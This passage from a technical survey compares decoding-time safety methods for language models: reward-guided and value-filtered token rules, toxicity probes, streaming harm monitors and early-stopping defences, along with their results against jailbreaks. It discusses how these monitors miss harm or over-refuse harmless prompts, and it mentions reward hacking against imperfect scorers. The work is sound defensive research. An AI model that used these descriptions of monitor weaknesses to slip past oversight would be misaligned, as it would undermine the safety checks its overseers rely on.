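Pure re-ranking uses the model's probabilities only to list the candidate tokens. Three other rules also use the probabilities to choose among the candidates. The rules differ in how far a token's probe score can outweigh its probability, and therefore in how often they change a response that needed no change.

### Adding, reweighting and filtering

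Let $\pi$ be a candidate token's probability under the base distribution and $V$ its score. $V$ can be any safety score, but the rules are easiest to compare when $V$ is the value, which is the probability that the output ends safely if the model continues from that token.

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, rank the top $k$ tokens by a sum:

$$s = \mathrm{LM} + w \cdot r$$

Here $r$ is a reward model's score for the text with the candidate appended, and $w$ sets its weight. The greedy version picks the candidate with the highest sum, and the stochastic version samples from the softmax of the sums. LM is the model's "assigned output" for the token, which could mean a probability or its logarithm. Einbinder and colleagues read it as a probability, Rashid and colleagues as a logarithm. If one token has a probability of 3% and another has a probability of one in a million, the probabilities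 differ by about 0.03, so at $w = 1$ a slightly higher reward score puts the second token ahead. Their logarithms differ by more than 10, so under that reading the second token would need a reward score more than 10 higher.

Exponential reweighting multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the score:

$$p \propto \pi\, e^{\lambda V}$$

Multiplying the model's probability $\pi$ by $e^{\lambda V}$ and normalizing gives a distribution whose logarithm is $\log \pi + \lambda V$ plus a constant. Stochastic ARGS with log-probabilities and a temperature of 1 therefore samples from the same distribution. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule with a learned value $V$.

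Filtering drops every token whose value is below a threshold $c$ and rescales the rest:

$$p = \frac{\pi}{Z_c} \ \text{ if } V \ge c, \qquad p = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

where $Z_c$ is the total base probability of the surviving tokens.

### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose a designer wants a high expected score but also wants to stay close to the base model. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/\pi_i)$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $p$ moves weight onto tokens that the model finds improbable. The designer then maximises

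$$\sum_i p_i V_i - \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\pi_i}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives

$$V_i - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_i} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

so $\log(p_i/\pi_i)$ equals $\lambda V_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every token. Hence $p_i \propto \pi_i e^{\lambda V_i}$. The objective is concave, so this is the only maximum. A larger $\lambda$ makes departures from the base model cheaper.

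The filter instead produces the distribution closest to $\pi$ in KL divergence among those that give no probability to tokens with a value below $c$. Its KL divergence from $\pi$ is $\log(1/Z_c)$.

Einbinder and colleagues show that exponential reweighting can also enforce a threshold. If the *average* value of the next token must be at least $c$, the distribution closest to the base model's is again an exponential reweighting, with a $\lambda$ that changes at every step. Where the base model already meets the target, $\lambda$ is zero and the probabilities stay the same. The methods they compare against in their experiments use a fixed $\lambda$, which keeps changing the probabilities even on harmless requests.

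All of this optimises one token at a time, which is not the same as optimising whole responses. With a safe-or-unsafe reward, the same objective for whole responses multiplies the probability of each safe response by $e^\lambda$ and leaves the unsafe ones alone. A share $V$ of a token's continuations gets that factor, so the matching rule for the next token is

$$p \propto \pi\,\bigl(1 + (e^{\lambda} - 1)V\bigr)$$

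For large $\lambda$ this approaches $p \propto \pi V$, the rule that Yang and Klein derived from Bayes' theorem. If the values of $V$ were exact, that rule would produce only safe responses, in the same proportions as the base model's safe responses. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that their version of the token rule does not correspond to any single policy for complete responses. So calling a token rule "optimal" means only that it is optimal for choosing the next token.

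### One choice under every rule

Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model has five candidates with these values and probabilities. The table uses the values as scores for the two re-ranking rules.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | |
| Base model | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0.23 |
| Highest score (as in RDS) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.95 |
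| Softmax of scores (as in SafeSteer) | 13% | 14% | 17% | 26% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Additive, greedy, $w = 0.5$ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Additive, greedy, $w = 1$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Product $\pi V$ | 22% | 16% | 26% | 24% | 12% | 0.46 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 3$ | 24% | 14% | 17% | 27% | 18% | 0.50 |
| Exponential, $\lambda = 7.5$ | 2% | 1% | 4% | 40% | 53% | 0.85 |
| Filter, $c = 0.5$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |

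The additive rows use probabilities, so the greedy rule switches from A, the most dangerous token, to E, the least probable one, when $w$ passes 0.55. It never picks D, the obvious compromise. With log-probabilities, it would pick A up to $w = 2.8$, then D, and then E from $w = 5.6$.

At $\lambda = 3$ the exponential rule reaches an average value of 0.50, but 55% of the probability is still on tokens with values below 0.5. The filter applies the same threshold to each token, so it removes A, B and C.

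Raising $\lambda$ to 7.5 gives the exponential rule the same average as the filter. The exponential rule is then slightly closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.08 against the filter's 2.30. It is always at least as close, because by construction it minimizes KL divergence for a given average. But it makes E more likely than D, whereas the filter, which only D and E pass, keeps the base model's 7-to-3 ratio of D to E.

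Now suppose the request is harmless and the values are 0.980, 0.978, 0.981, 0.979 and 0.985. The filter changes nothing. The exponential rule, even at $\lambda = 7.5$, moves no probability by more than half a percentage point. Taking the highest score still selects E every time, although its value is only about 0.005 higher. The softmax gives each token about 20%, so the model's most likely token falls from 50% to 20%.

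### The top score is partly a mistake

Long candidate lists can mislead RDS because the highest score may be partly a lucky error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. It concerns a different setting, the choice between proposed improvements to a system, but the same arithmetic applies here. Let $h^2$ be the share of the variance between candidates' scores that reflects true differences, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, and $\kappa_K$ the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten). If the true scores and errors are normal and independent, the winner's lead over the average candidate is

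$$\underbrace{\sigma \kappa_K}_{\text{measured}} = \underbrace{h^2 \sigma \kappa_K}_{\text{real}} + \underbrace{(1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa_K}_{\text{error}}$$

When the next token could determine whether an answer becomes harmful, the candidates' true values might have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the probe's errors one of 0.1. Then $h^2 = 0.9$, and only a tenth of the winner's lead is error. On a harmless request, the true values might have a standard deviation of only 0.005. With the same errors, $h^2$ is about 0.0025 and the winner's lead is almost entirely error, so the rule selects every token of the answer by the probe's noise.

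Random errors in the probe's scores don't push the text in any particular direction. But a probe that consistently overrates legal warnings would make the text drift towards them, because choosing the highest-scoring option favours the same mistake every time.

Researchers have studied optimisation against an imperfect scorer mostly for whole answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, so that the true score was always available. As optimisation against an imperfect copy of that model continued, the true score first rose and eventually fell, both with reinforcement learning and with picking the best of $n$ samples. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall is unavoidable for a broad class of selection rules, and recommends hedging, which means keeping selection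 weak enough that the true score doesn't start to fall. Training the scorer on more comparisons helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, with both best-of-$n$ and exponential reweighting. Averaging several reward models also reduces the problem without removing it, according to work that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) finds the same problem in beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the best-scoring ones. Considering more candidates in beam search can eventually make the result worse.

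Khanov and colleagues saw a similar curve when they applied ARGS to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then declined, and the text became less coherent when $w$ was large. Errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline, because the researchers used the same model to steer the text and to grade it. They suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately but make the rest of the answer worse. Raising $k$ from 10 to 40 made little difference, presumably because the language model's probabilities still counted against improbable tokens.

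At $w = 1.5$, the average reward for ARGS was 19.56% above that of greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one in 64% of 300 comparisons. The ARGS answer was rated at least as good as one from ordinary top-k sampling in 54% of comparisons. Since ties count in favour of ARGS, the 54% result shows little or no improvement over sampling.

The results of Mudgal and colleagues fit the noise explanation better. When the reward was the length of the answer, which a program can measure exactly, exponential reweighting of single tokens achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than two common fine-tuning methods. They then used a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness, and token-by-token control offered little improvement over the other methods. Their value models picked the preferred of two complete answers only 63% of the time, compared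 with 50% for random guessing.

Choosing among blocks of tokens worked much better. The system sampled several continuations of up to 32 tokens, kept the one with the highest value, and repeated. Longer blocks generally gave better results. Blocks of 32 tokens differ more in their true values than single tokens do, which would raise $h^2$ for the same scorer. Picking the best of several complete answers worked even better on this task.

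### SASA

SASA applies exponential reweighting to toxicity. Its probe needs no iterative training. Ko and colleagues ran about two million human-rated online comments through the language model and took the hidden state at each comment's last token. About 1.4 million comments had a toxicity rating of exactly zero and counted as non-toxic, and the remaining 600,000 counted as toxic. If both groups follow normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ (non-toxic) and $\mu_2$ (toxic) and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best boundary between them is linear and has a closed form:

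$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}$$

The difference between the means points from toxic to non-toxic text. Multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which comments vary widely for other reasons. About 500,000 comments would have been enough, since accuracy barely improved beyond that.

During generation, SASA computes each candidate's margin, the signed distance of its look-ahead state $h$ from the boundary:

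$$m = \frac{w^\top(h - b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A softmax over the candidates turns the margins into numbers $\pi_m$ that sum to 1, and SASA samples from

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\text{logits} + \beta\,\pi_m)$$

This is the exponential rule with $\pi_m$ as the score and $\beta$ as $\lambda$, and Ko and colleagues prove that it is optimal using the derivation above. The proof does not establish whether $\pi_m$ measures toxicity well.

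As in SafeSteer's softmax, any term shared by all the candidates' scores cancels out. In SASA, this includes the position of the boundary, $b$, so SASA steers a polite text as strongly as an abusive one if the candidates' margins differ by the same amounts.

Ko and colleagues illustrate a single step with five candidates. The model gave "and" a probability of 0.58, "which" 0.31, "even" 0.04, "as" 0.04 and "so" 0.03. After the adjustment, "even" had 0.99 and "which" had 0.01. At $\beta = 500$, the strongest setting in their experiments, a difference of 0.016 between two normalised margins is enough for a reversal of this size, so SASA behaves almost like pure re-ranking.

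The main test used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that reliably lead language models to produce toxic text. For each prompt, Llama-2-7B generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored each continuation between 0 and 1. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one score above 0.5. RAD, the main competing method, uses the same formula with a separate reward model as its scorer.

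| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| RAD, $\beta = 500$ | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
| SASA, $\beta = 10$ | 0.829 | 94.2% | 5.72 |
| SASA, $\beta = 100$ | 0.528 | 56.9% | 7.03 |
| SASA, $\beta = 300$ | 0.442 | 46.8% | 7.17 |
| SASA, $\beta = 500$ | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |
| SASA, $\beta = 500$, with word filter | 0.178 | 8.0% | 19.66 |

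SASA halves the worst-case toxicity with a moderate rise in perplexity (an imperfect measure of fluency), and its linear probe on the model's own states does slightly better here than RAD's separate reward model. But on ordinary prompts, SASA raised perplexity more than RAD did for the same average maximum toxicity of about 0.145, from 5.14 to 7.34 compared with 6.41 for RAD, though SASA could reach a lower toxicity than RAD could. SASA worked best on an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it cut the toxic rate on the challenging prompts from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a model's hidden states carry more information about toxicity.

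Increasing $\beta$ from 300 to 500 changed very little. If SASA already chooses the candidate with the largest margin nearly every time, a larger $\beta$ cannot help, and the remaining toxicity comes from the probe or the candidates. Some of it clearly comes from the candidates, because a few prompts break off in the middle of a swear word, for instance after the letter "F", and the model completes it.

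The word filter sets the probability of 403 banned words to zero. It removes most of the remaining toxicity, as measured by Perspective API, but nearly triples perplexity. Even at $\beta = 10$, where SASA itself has little effect, combining it with the filter gives a perplexity of 14.15. The filter bans words regardless of context, and on these prompts it often bans words to which the model gives high probability.

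### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues also ban tokens, but they decide again at each step, based on the estimated value. Their probe is a three-layer network on the writing model's hidden states. They trained it on that model's answers to 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 answers per prompt, each labeled safe or unsafe.

1. The system draws one token from the base distribution and computes its estimated value $\hat V$ with a look-ahead.
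2. If $\hat V \ge c$, it accepts the token and moves on.
3. Otherwise it draws $K - 1$ more tokens ($K$ is 40 in the main tests) and accepts the first one that passes.
4. If none passes, it falls back on the drawn token with the highest $\hat V$.

Drawing tokens from the model until one passes the probe's filter gives exactly the filtered distribution, without scoring the whole vocabulary. In the worked example, the surviving tokens have a total probability of 10%, so ten draws would all fail 35% of the time and forty draws 1.5% of the time. If every draw fails, the system falls back on re-ranking the drawn tokens by the probe's score alone, which again favors tokens the probe has scored wrongly.

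If the filter uses the true value, it cannot make the model less safe on average. The value before a token is the probability-weighted average of the candidates' values. If that average is at least $c$, every token the filter removes is below average, so removing it raises the average of the rest. If the average is below $c$, every surviving token is above it. So no single step lowers the chance of a safe finish, and working backwards from the last token extends this result to the whole response. Every accepted token also has a value of at least $c$, so the chance of a safe finish stays at or above $c$.

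The same reasoning shows that the filter can reject every candidate only at the first step. If the candidates' average score is at least $c$, at least one of them must score $c$ or higher. So once the filter has accepted a token, every later step has at least one token that passes.

Individual answers can still get worse. Two of Einbinder and colleagues' examples show the filter improving one answer and worsening another. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model offered advice for people with "a fascination for heists", while the filtered answer discussed jewellery appraisal. Asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested legal hobbies. The filter rejected one word of that refusal, and the new sentence led to "That said, I can tell you" and a description of the device. The probe may have misjudged the rejected word, but even with a perfect value, the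 filter would sometimes replace an answer that was going to be safe with one that turns out unsafe.

### How often the filter interrupts a safe answer

The threshold $c$ also limits unneeded interventions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, and a filter stops each answer at the first token whose value is below $c = 0.1$. By the definition of the value, fewer than one in ten of the stopped answers would have ended safely, so the filter stops at least nine unsafe answers for every safe one. Since only 100 answers are unsafe, it can stop at most 11 safe ones, or 1.2% of the 900. With $c = 0.5$, it stops at least one unsafe answer for every safe one, so the limit is 100 safe answers, or 11.1%.

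In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is safe, the share of safe answers that the filter interrupts is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Einbinder and colleagues prove this for each prompt with a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Theirs is

$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which measures how many times likelier the text so far is among the model's unsafe answers than among its safe ones. It starts at 1, and among safe answers its expected value stays at 1. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of its ever reaching $k$ is at most $1/k$. When the value falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds of an unsafe finish rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so $S_t$ reaches 9, which can happen in at most a ninth of safe answers. A fall to 0.1 multiplies the odds by 81. Prompts may differ in how often the model answers them safely, but after averaging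 over safe answers the bound depends only on the overall share.

The bound is useful when the model is already mostly safe. In the worked example, only 23% of answers are safe, and at $c = 0.5$ the formula gives a limit of over 300%, which is too high to constrain anything.

### Calibrating a learned value

The proof assumes the true value, so it may not hold for a learned one. For example, the score of a probe that is too pessimistic might drop below $c$ in every safe answer. Einbinder and colleagues' probe separates safe from unsafe answers well, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.96, but its probabilities are inaccurate, so a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of safety. Depending on the dataset and the part of the answer, the probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. This is probably partly because the training loss gives extra weight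 to unsafe and difficult examples.

Calibration restores the limit by setting the threshold $c$ from examples. The researchers let the unmodified model answer a separate set of prompts, keep the $n$ safe answers and record the lowest $\hat V$ in each. The filter would have interrupted exactly the answers whose lowest value is below $c$. To interrupt at most a share $\alpha$ of safe answers, they choose the highest $c$ with at most $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1$ recorded minimums below it. With 860 safe answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 42 minimums can be below $c$, so $c$ is the 43rd-lowest minimum.

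This works for any probe, however bad, as long as the calibration answers and the later ones come from the same source, but a bad probe ends up with a low threshold that does little for safety. The limit is an average over all safe answers, so questions about medicines or weapons could trigger the filter far more often than $\alpha$ if everyday questions trigger it less often. The guarantee doesn't hold for a service whose users ask different questions from those in the calibration set.

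### Safety gained per answer changed

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the results at different settings were as follows.

| Permitted share of safe answers interrupted ($\alpha$) | Answers left unchanged | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 83.0% |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.45 | 44.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.65 | 31.4% | 96.0% |
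| 0.85 | 12.8% | 96.0% |

The strictest limit on unneeded interventions, $\alpha = 0.05$, did not measurably improve safety. The filter changed about 17% of all answers at this setting. If it changed only 5% of the safe answers, it must have changed roughly 80% of the unsafe ones, so it did detect unsafe answers, but the replacements were mostly unsafe too. This happened because the threshold $c$ was low, and a token with a value just above $c$ passes even when most of its continuations are unsafe. BeaverTails, another safety dataset, shows the same pattern.

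Real gains therefore required a much looser limit. Of every 100 answers, 84 were already safe, and at $\alpha = 0.45$ the filter may interrupt up to about 38 of those, for a net gain of about ten safe answers. Interruption does not necessarily make an answer worse, but a 45% limit is less reassuring than a 5% limit.

At most settings, the fallback occurred in no more than a tenth of answers. On HH-RLHF at $\alpha = 0.85$, it occurred in about 70%, and raising the number of draws from 10 to 80 made no difference. Apparently, nothing above the threshold was available to draw at that setting. With true values, this could happen only at the first token.

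### Rivals with the same probe

Einbinder and colleagues used the same probe with ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, which accepts each sampled token with a probability that rises with its score. This makes the comparison of rules fair because no method benefits from a better scorer. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets.

At the same level of safety, filtered answers were much more similar to the base model's answers than those from the other methods were. Filtering balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, doing better in some cases but showing no advantage on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. On prompts that the base model already answered safely, the other methods lost some safety and helpfulness, while filtering did not.

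Part of the similarity may come from how the methods sample tokens. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever that draw passes, so an answer the filter never changes matches the base model's word for word. Controlled decoding draws a batch of tokens and then samples from the batch, which would produce different wording even if it left every probability unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues report that the competing methods changed every answer, but two ordinary samples from the same model would usually differ as well.

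An error in the probe's score affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the worked example, suppose the probe scores token C slightly more than 0.1 too high, putting it just over 0.5. C then passes the filter, and its probability jumps from 0 to 60%. Under the exponential rule with $\lambda = 7.5$, the same error raises C from 4% to 9%. If the error instead raises A's score from 0.10 to 0.30, the filter's output doesn't change, while the exponential rule raises A from under 2% to 6%. Einbinder and colleagues prove bounds on the worst-case change under each rule. The bound for the exponential rule grows with $\lambda$ times the size of the error, while the bound for the filter depends on how much probability lies close to the threshold.

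Errors hurt the filter most when safe tokens are unlikely. If safe tokens have a combined probability of 1% and the probe wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones, more than 80% of the tokens that pass are unsafe.

To test robustness, the team added random noise to the value estimates. The filter produced more safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it already led without noise, and its lead mostly reflects stronger steering. Controlled decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, where the score can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by at most 22%, so noise in the score could have little effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding's rate of safe answers was 79.5% both without noise and at the highest noise level, while the filter's fell from 93.5% to 87.5%.

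All the safety figures depend on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which labelled the probe's training data and also judged the final answers, using the same instructions. The researchers checked it against their own labels on 280 examples and agreed with 91.4% of its verdicts, after adjusting the instructions to improve agreement. Because the probe learns the judge's mistakes, steering towards high scores favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts. At the stronger settings, only 4% to 7% of filtered answers were judged unsafe, and a judge that is wrong about one time in twelve is not accurate enough to establish the true rate. The comparison between rules is more trustworthy than the absolute figures because all the rules used the same probe and judge. However, steering harder can also lead to more answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

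## When to intervene, and stopping compared with steering

A system whose probe scores every token can intervene at any token. Intervening is most useful around the point where the model settles into refusing or complying, which usually but not always comes early. The right intervention depends largely on how often the probe's alarms are false.

### The first few tokens

Safety training mostly shapes how a response begins. Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with versions without that training. After harmful requests, the two differed mainly in their probabilities for the first few tokens. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the other version would. This helps explain why making Qwen2-7B start with "I'm" cut its compliance so sharply in SecDecoding's tests.

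If so, most of the benefit of steering should also come early, and SafeSteer's results are consistent with this. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of steps at which the probe re-ranks the candidates from 0 to 20, in increments of five, and found that steering more steps did not make the models much safer. Their explanation is that a response that begins as a refusal continues as one without further steering.

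This result weakens one argument for steering throughout a response, that one safe token doesn't guarantee the next will be safe. On these models, a few safe tokens seem to make the following ones much more likely to be safe. But steering later tokens may instead have added little because SafeSteer's probe gets worse at separating harmful from harmless outputs as the response goes on. The test also ends at token 20, only a sentence or two into the response.

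A probe that ran only for the first 20 tokens of a 300-token answer would need a fifteenth of the look-aheads required to run it throughout. But it would offer little protection against harmful text that starts later, which is also the weakness of the safety training it is supposed to back up.

### Harm that starts later

Li and colleagues give an example of what such a probe would miss. The opening of a response needs no steering because it calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities. The response then continues, "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity", and gives a step-by-step guide.

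The Streaming Content Monitor, a separate guard model trained on FineHarm's token labels, stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. In a 300-token response, 30% is 90 tokens, well past the point where SafeSteer's test ended. Because the monitor detects harm with some delay, the harm will often have begun earlier than these figures suggest.

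Checking only at the end also works badly. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* introduces SafeProbing, which pauses at random tokens and temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" to the partial response. It then measures how likely a safety-tuned copy of the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the average loss on those words falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability above 14% per token, the system stops the response. The signal is strongest right after a harmful passage and fades as the text continues.

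The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave a safe output under three jailbreaks, depending on how many tokens the system checked.

| Tokens checked | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Only the finished response | 28.8% | 33.1% | 61.5% |
| 5% | 93.1% | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| 20% | 96.0% | 87.9% | 95.6% |

Checking one token in twenty already gives most of the gain. Some of this gain would appear with any detector, because fifteen checks at the same threshold have more chances to trigger than one. The gain also depends on the model. For Mistral-7B, a single check at the end already gave safe outputs in 76% to 91% of cases.

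### Predicting harm while the text is still safe

An alarm that triggers only after harmful text appears is too late to keep the user from seeing that text. The *SingProbe Technical Report* therefore tests whether its probe's score on a harmless opening predicts whether the rest of the response will be harmful. The test used 500 pairs, each consisting of a request and a response opening labelled safe, with 350 pairs drawn from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. The probe scored each opening at its last token. Ling-3.0-flash then continued each opening eight times, and a separate guard model judged the results.

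About 12% of the continuations were unsafe. The rate was 2% in the group of openings with the lowest scores and rose through 8%, 14%, 16% and 20% to 43% in the group with the highest. The openings contained no harmful text, so the probe cannot have been reacting to any.

The probe's scores may have reflected the request, though. Harmful requests would tend to produce both higher scores and more unsafe continuations, which alone could create much of the trend. The experiment therefore shows that the probe can distinguish risky conversations from safe ones early, but not that it can identify the riskier of two continuations of the same conversation. Even in the highest group, 57% of the continuations were safe, so stopping every response in that group would be wrong more often than right.

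In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to predict the outcome even earlier, from the hidden states just after the first generated token. For each layer, they fit a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They keep the dimensions with the largest weights, group those that rise and fall together, and average each group. A small neural network then makes the prediction from the group averages of all layers. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers per response to 648 and made the predictions more accurate.

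With Llama-3.1-8B and requests from the HarmEval benchmark, ForeSight was right about 79% of the time. Always predicting "safe" would have been right about 60% of the time, since roughly that share of the responses was safe. One token therefore provides useful information, but far from enough to justify stopping a response. Some of the higher scores rest on very few harmful examples. On the same benchmark with Qwen3-8B, ForeSight has an accuracy of 98.9% and an F1 of 83%, but the three judges agreed on a harmful label for only nine of 467 responses. The published scores fit a test set of 94 responses in which ForeSight caught the only harmful one and raised one false alarm.

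The predictions also generalize poorly to new data. When Wang and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on the other four, the average F1 for Llama was 42% to 59%, compared with 64% to 79% on familiar data. ForeSight's typical misses include harmful answers surrounded by disclaimers, and its typical false alarms are safe answers to sensitive questions. One would expect both kinds of error from a predictor whose only input is the request and one token.

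The system also used the prediction to steer. When the first token looked risky, the system drew another, up to a limit, and continued from the first that looked safe. In 25 cases where Llama's original answer was harmful, the system found a low-risk start for 21, and 17 of the final answers were safe. The experiment did not compare this method with redrawing at random. Some answers would have turned out safe anyway, because the cases were chosen for their harmful first answers and most of Llama's answers on this benchmark were not harmful.

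### A probe trained on pairs of continuations

*AERIC* (2026) is about harm that never becomes explicit, such as friendly but dangerous advice. Its monitor adds three linear scores. The first predicts whether harmful text will begin within a short span of text. The second detects supportive or de-escalating text and lowers the total, so that emotional but appropriate answers don't trigger the monitor. The third compares the current hidden state with a summary of the prompt, $p$.

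This last score is the most interesting one for steering because of how it is trained. The training data pairs a safe continuation of a prompt, with hidden state $h^{s}$, with an unsafe continuation of the same prompt, with hidden state $h^{u}$. The loss pushes the unsafe one's score above the safe one's by a margin of 1:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - w^\top(h^{u} - p) + w^\top(h^{s} - p)\bigr) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - w^\top(h^{u} - h^{s})\bigr)$$

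The prompt summary cancels, so the weights $w$ can only learn what separates two continuations of the same request. A steering method has to make a similar comparison, though the paired responses differ in much more than their next token. The probes of RDS and SafeSteer were trained without any examples of this comparison. AERIC uses the score only for monitoring. Adding it improved the AUC from 0.699 to 0.714 on a set of unsafe dialogues and from 0.843 to 0.858 on a set of harmful advice.

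AERIC's early alarms are harder to interpret because the test counts every alarm after a harmful prompt as a success, even if the model was refusing. The threshold allowed at most 10% of safe calibration examples to trigger the monitor. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor went off within eight tokens for 57.5% of HarmBench's harmful prompts and within 64 tokens for 64%. A streaming guard model from the Qwen3Guard family reached only 11% within 64 tokens. However, ForeSight's data include only nine clearly harmful responses, which suggests that Qwen3-8B refuses often. Many of AERIC's alarms therefore probably interrupted refusals, and the guard model may have been correct not to raise an alarm in those cases.

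### Pruning risky branches

In a further experiment, SingProbe compared continuations of the same text. It used 16 safe openings for which three to five of eight continuations had been unsafe, so both outcomes were clearly possible. For each opening, it sampled 24 different branches of 64 tokens and recorded the probe's score at the end of each. It then completed each of the 384 branches eight times, and the guard model judged all 3,072 results.

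Without pruning, about 76% of the completed responses were unsafe. Removing the half of the branches that the probe scored highest lowered this to 53%, and removing the top 90% lowered it to about 22%. Random pruning had no effect on the unsafe rate. With half the branches removed, the probe did as well as an ideal rule that knew each branch's actual unsafe rate. The drop from 76% to 53% implies that about 99% of the responses from the discarded half were unsafe. The probe was less good at ranking the remaining branches, where the ideal rule would have brought the unsafe rate close to zero.

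This is the best evidence so far that a probe's score can guide the choice between continuations, but the test used only sixteen hand-picked openings. The team also simulated the pruning on responses it had already generated, rather than testing a system that had to produce one answer. And it seems to have pruned the 384 branches as one pool. If so, some of the improvement may come from dropping the most dangerous openings altogether, which a real system can't do because it has to continue from whatever opening it has.

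The starting rate of 76% is odd, too. An opening's value is the average value of its continuations, so the branches should have ended badly about as often as the openings they came from, between 38% and 63% of the time. The SingProbe report does not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the 24 continuations had to be different. If the model tends to word its safe continuations the same way, removing duplicates raises the share of unsafe ones.

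A 64-token branch also gives the probe more text to score than a single candidate token does. Mudgal and colleagues likewise found that choosing between blocks worked better than choosing between tokens. But to keep one branch in ten, the model has to generate all ten.

### Stopping the response

AERIC leaves open what should happen after an alarm. It mentions stopping, asking the user a clarifying question, switching to a safer way of responding, and calling in a person. Most published systems stop generating text.

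SafeProbing replaces the rest of the response with a fixed refusal. Averaged over seven jailbreaks, this raised the share of safe outputs from 31% to 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 98% for Mistral-7B. With Qwen it also refused 18 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. *TrajGuard* tries to avoid such mistakes by adding a second check. It follows the hidden states over a sliding window and runs a separate check of the meaning only if the risk stays high. It can then interrupt or constrain the response. It stopped 95% of attacks on average across 12 kinds of jailbreak, with a false-alarm rate below 1.5%. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) uses a probe on a single middle layer to halt or modify a response.

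The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once it has flagged $k$ tokens as harmful, so the choice of $k$ sets the trade-off between precision and recall. As Li and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a low $k$ for children's services and a higher one for customer support, where an interrupted answer is more annoying than dangerous. A higher $k$ also lets users see more harmful words before the response stops.

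### Switching, inserting and replacing

SafeSwitch, by Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, changes how the model continues. They trained an addition to the matrix that produces the logits, using refusals that explain themselves. The system switches this refusal head on when the estimated risk exceeds 0.5. The risk is a product of two probe outputs:

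$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

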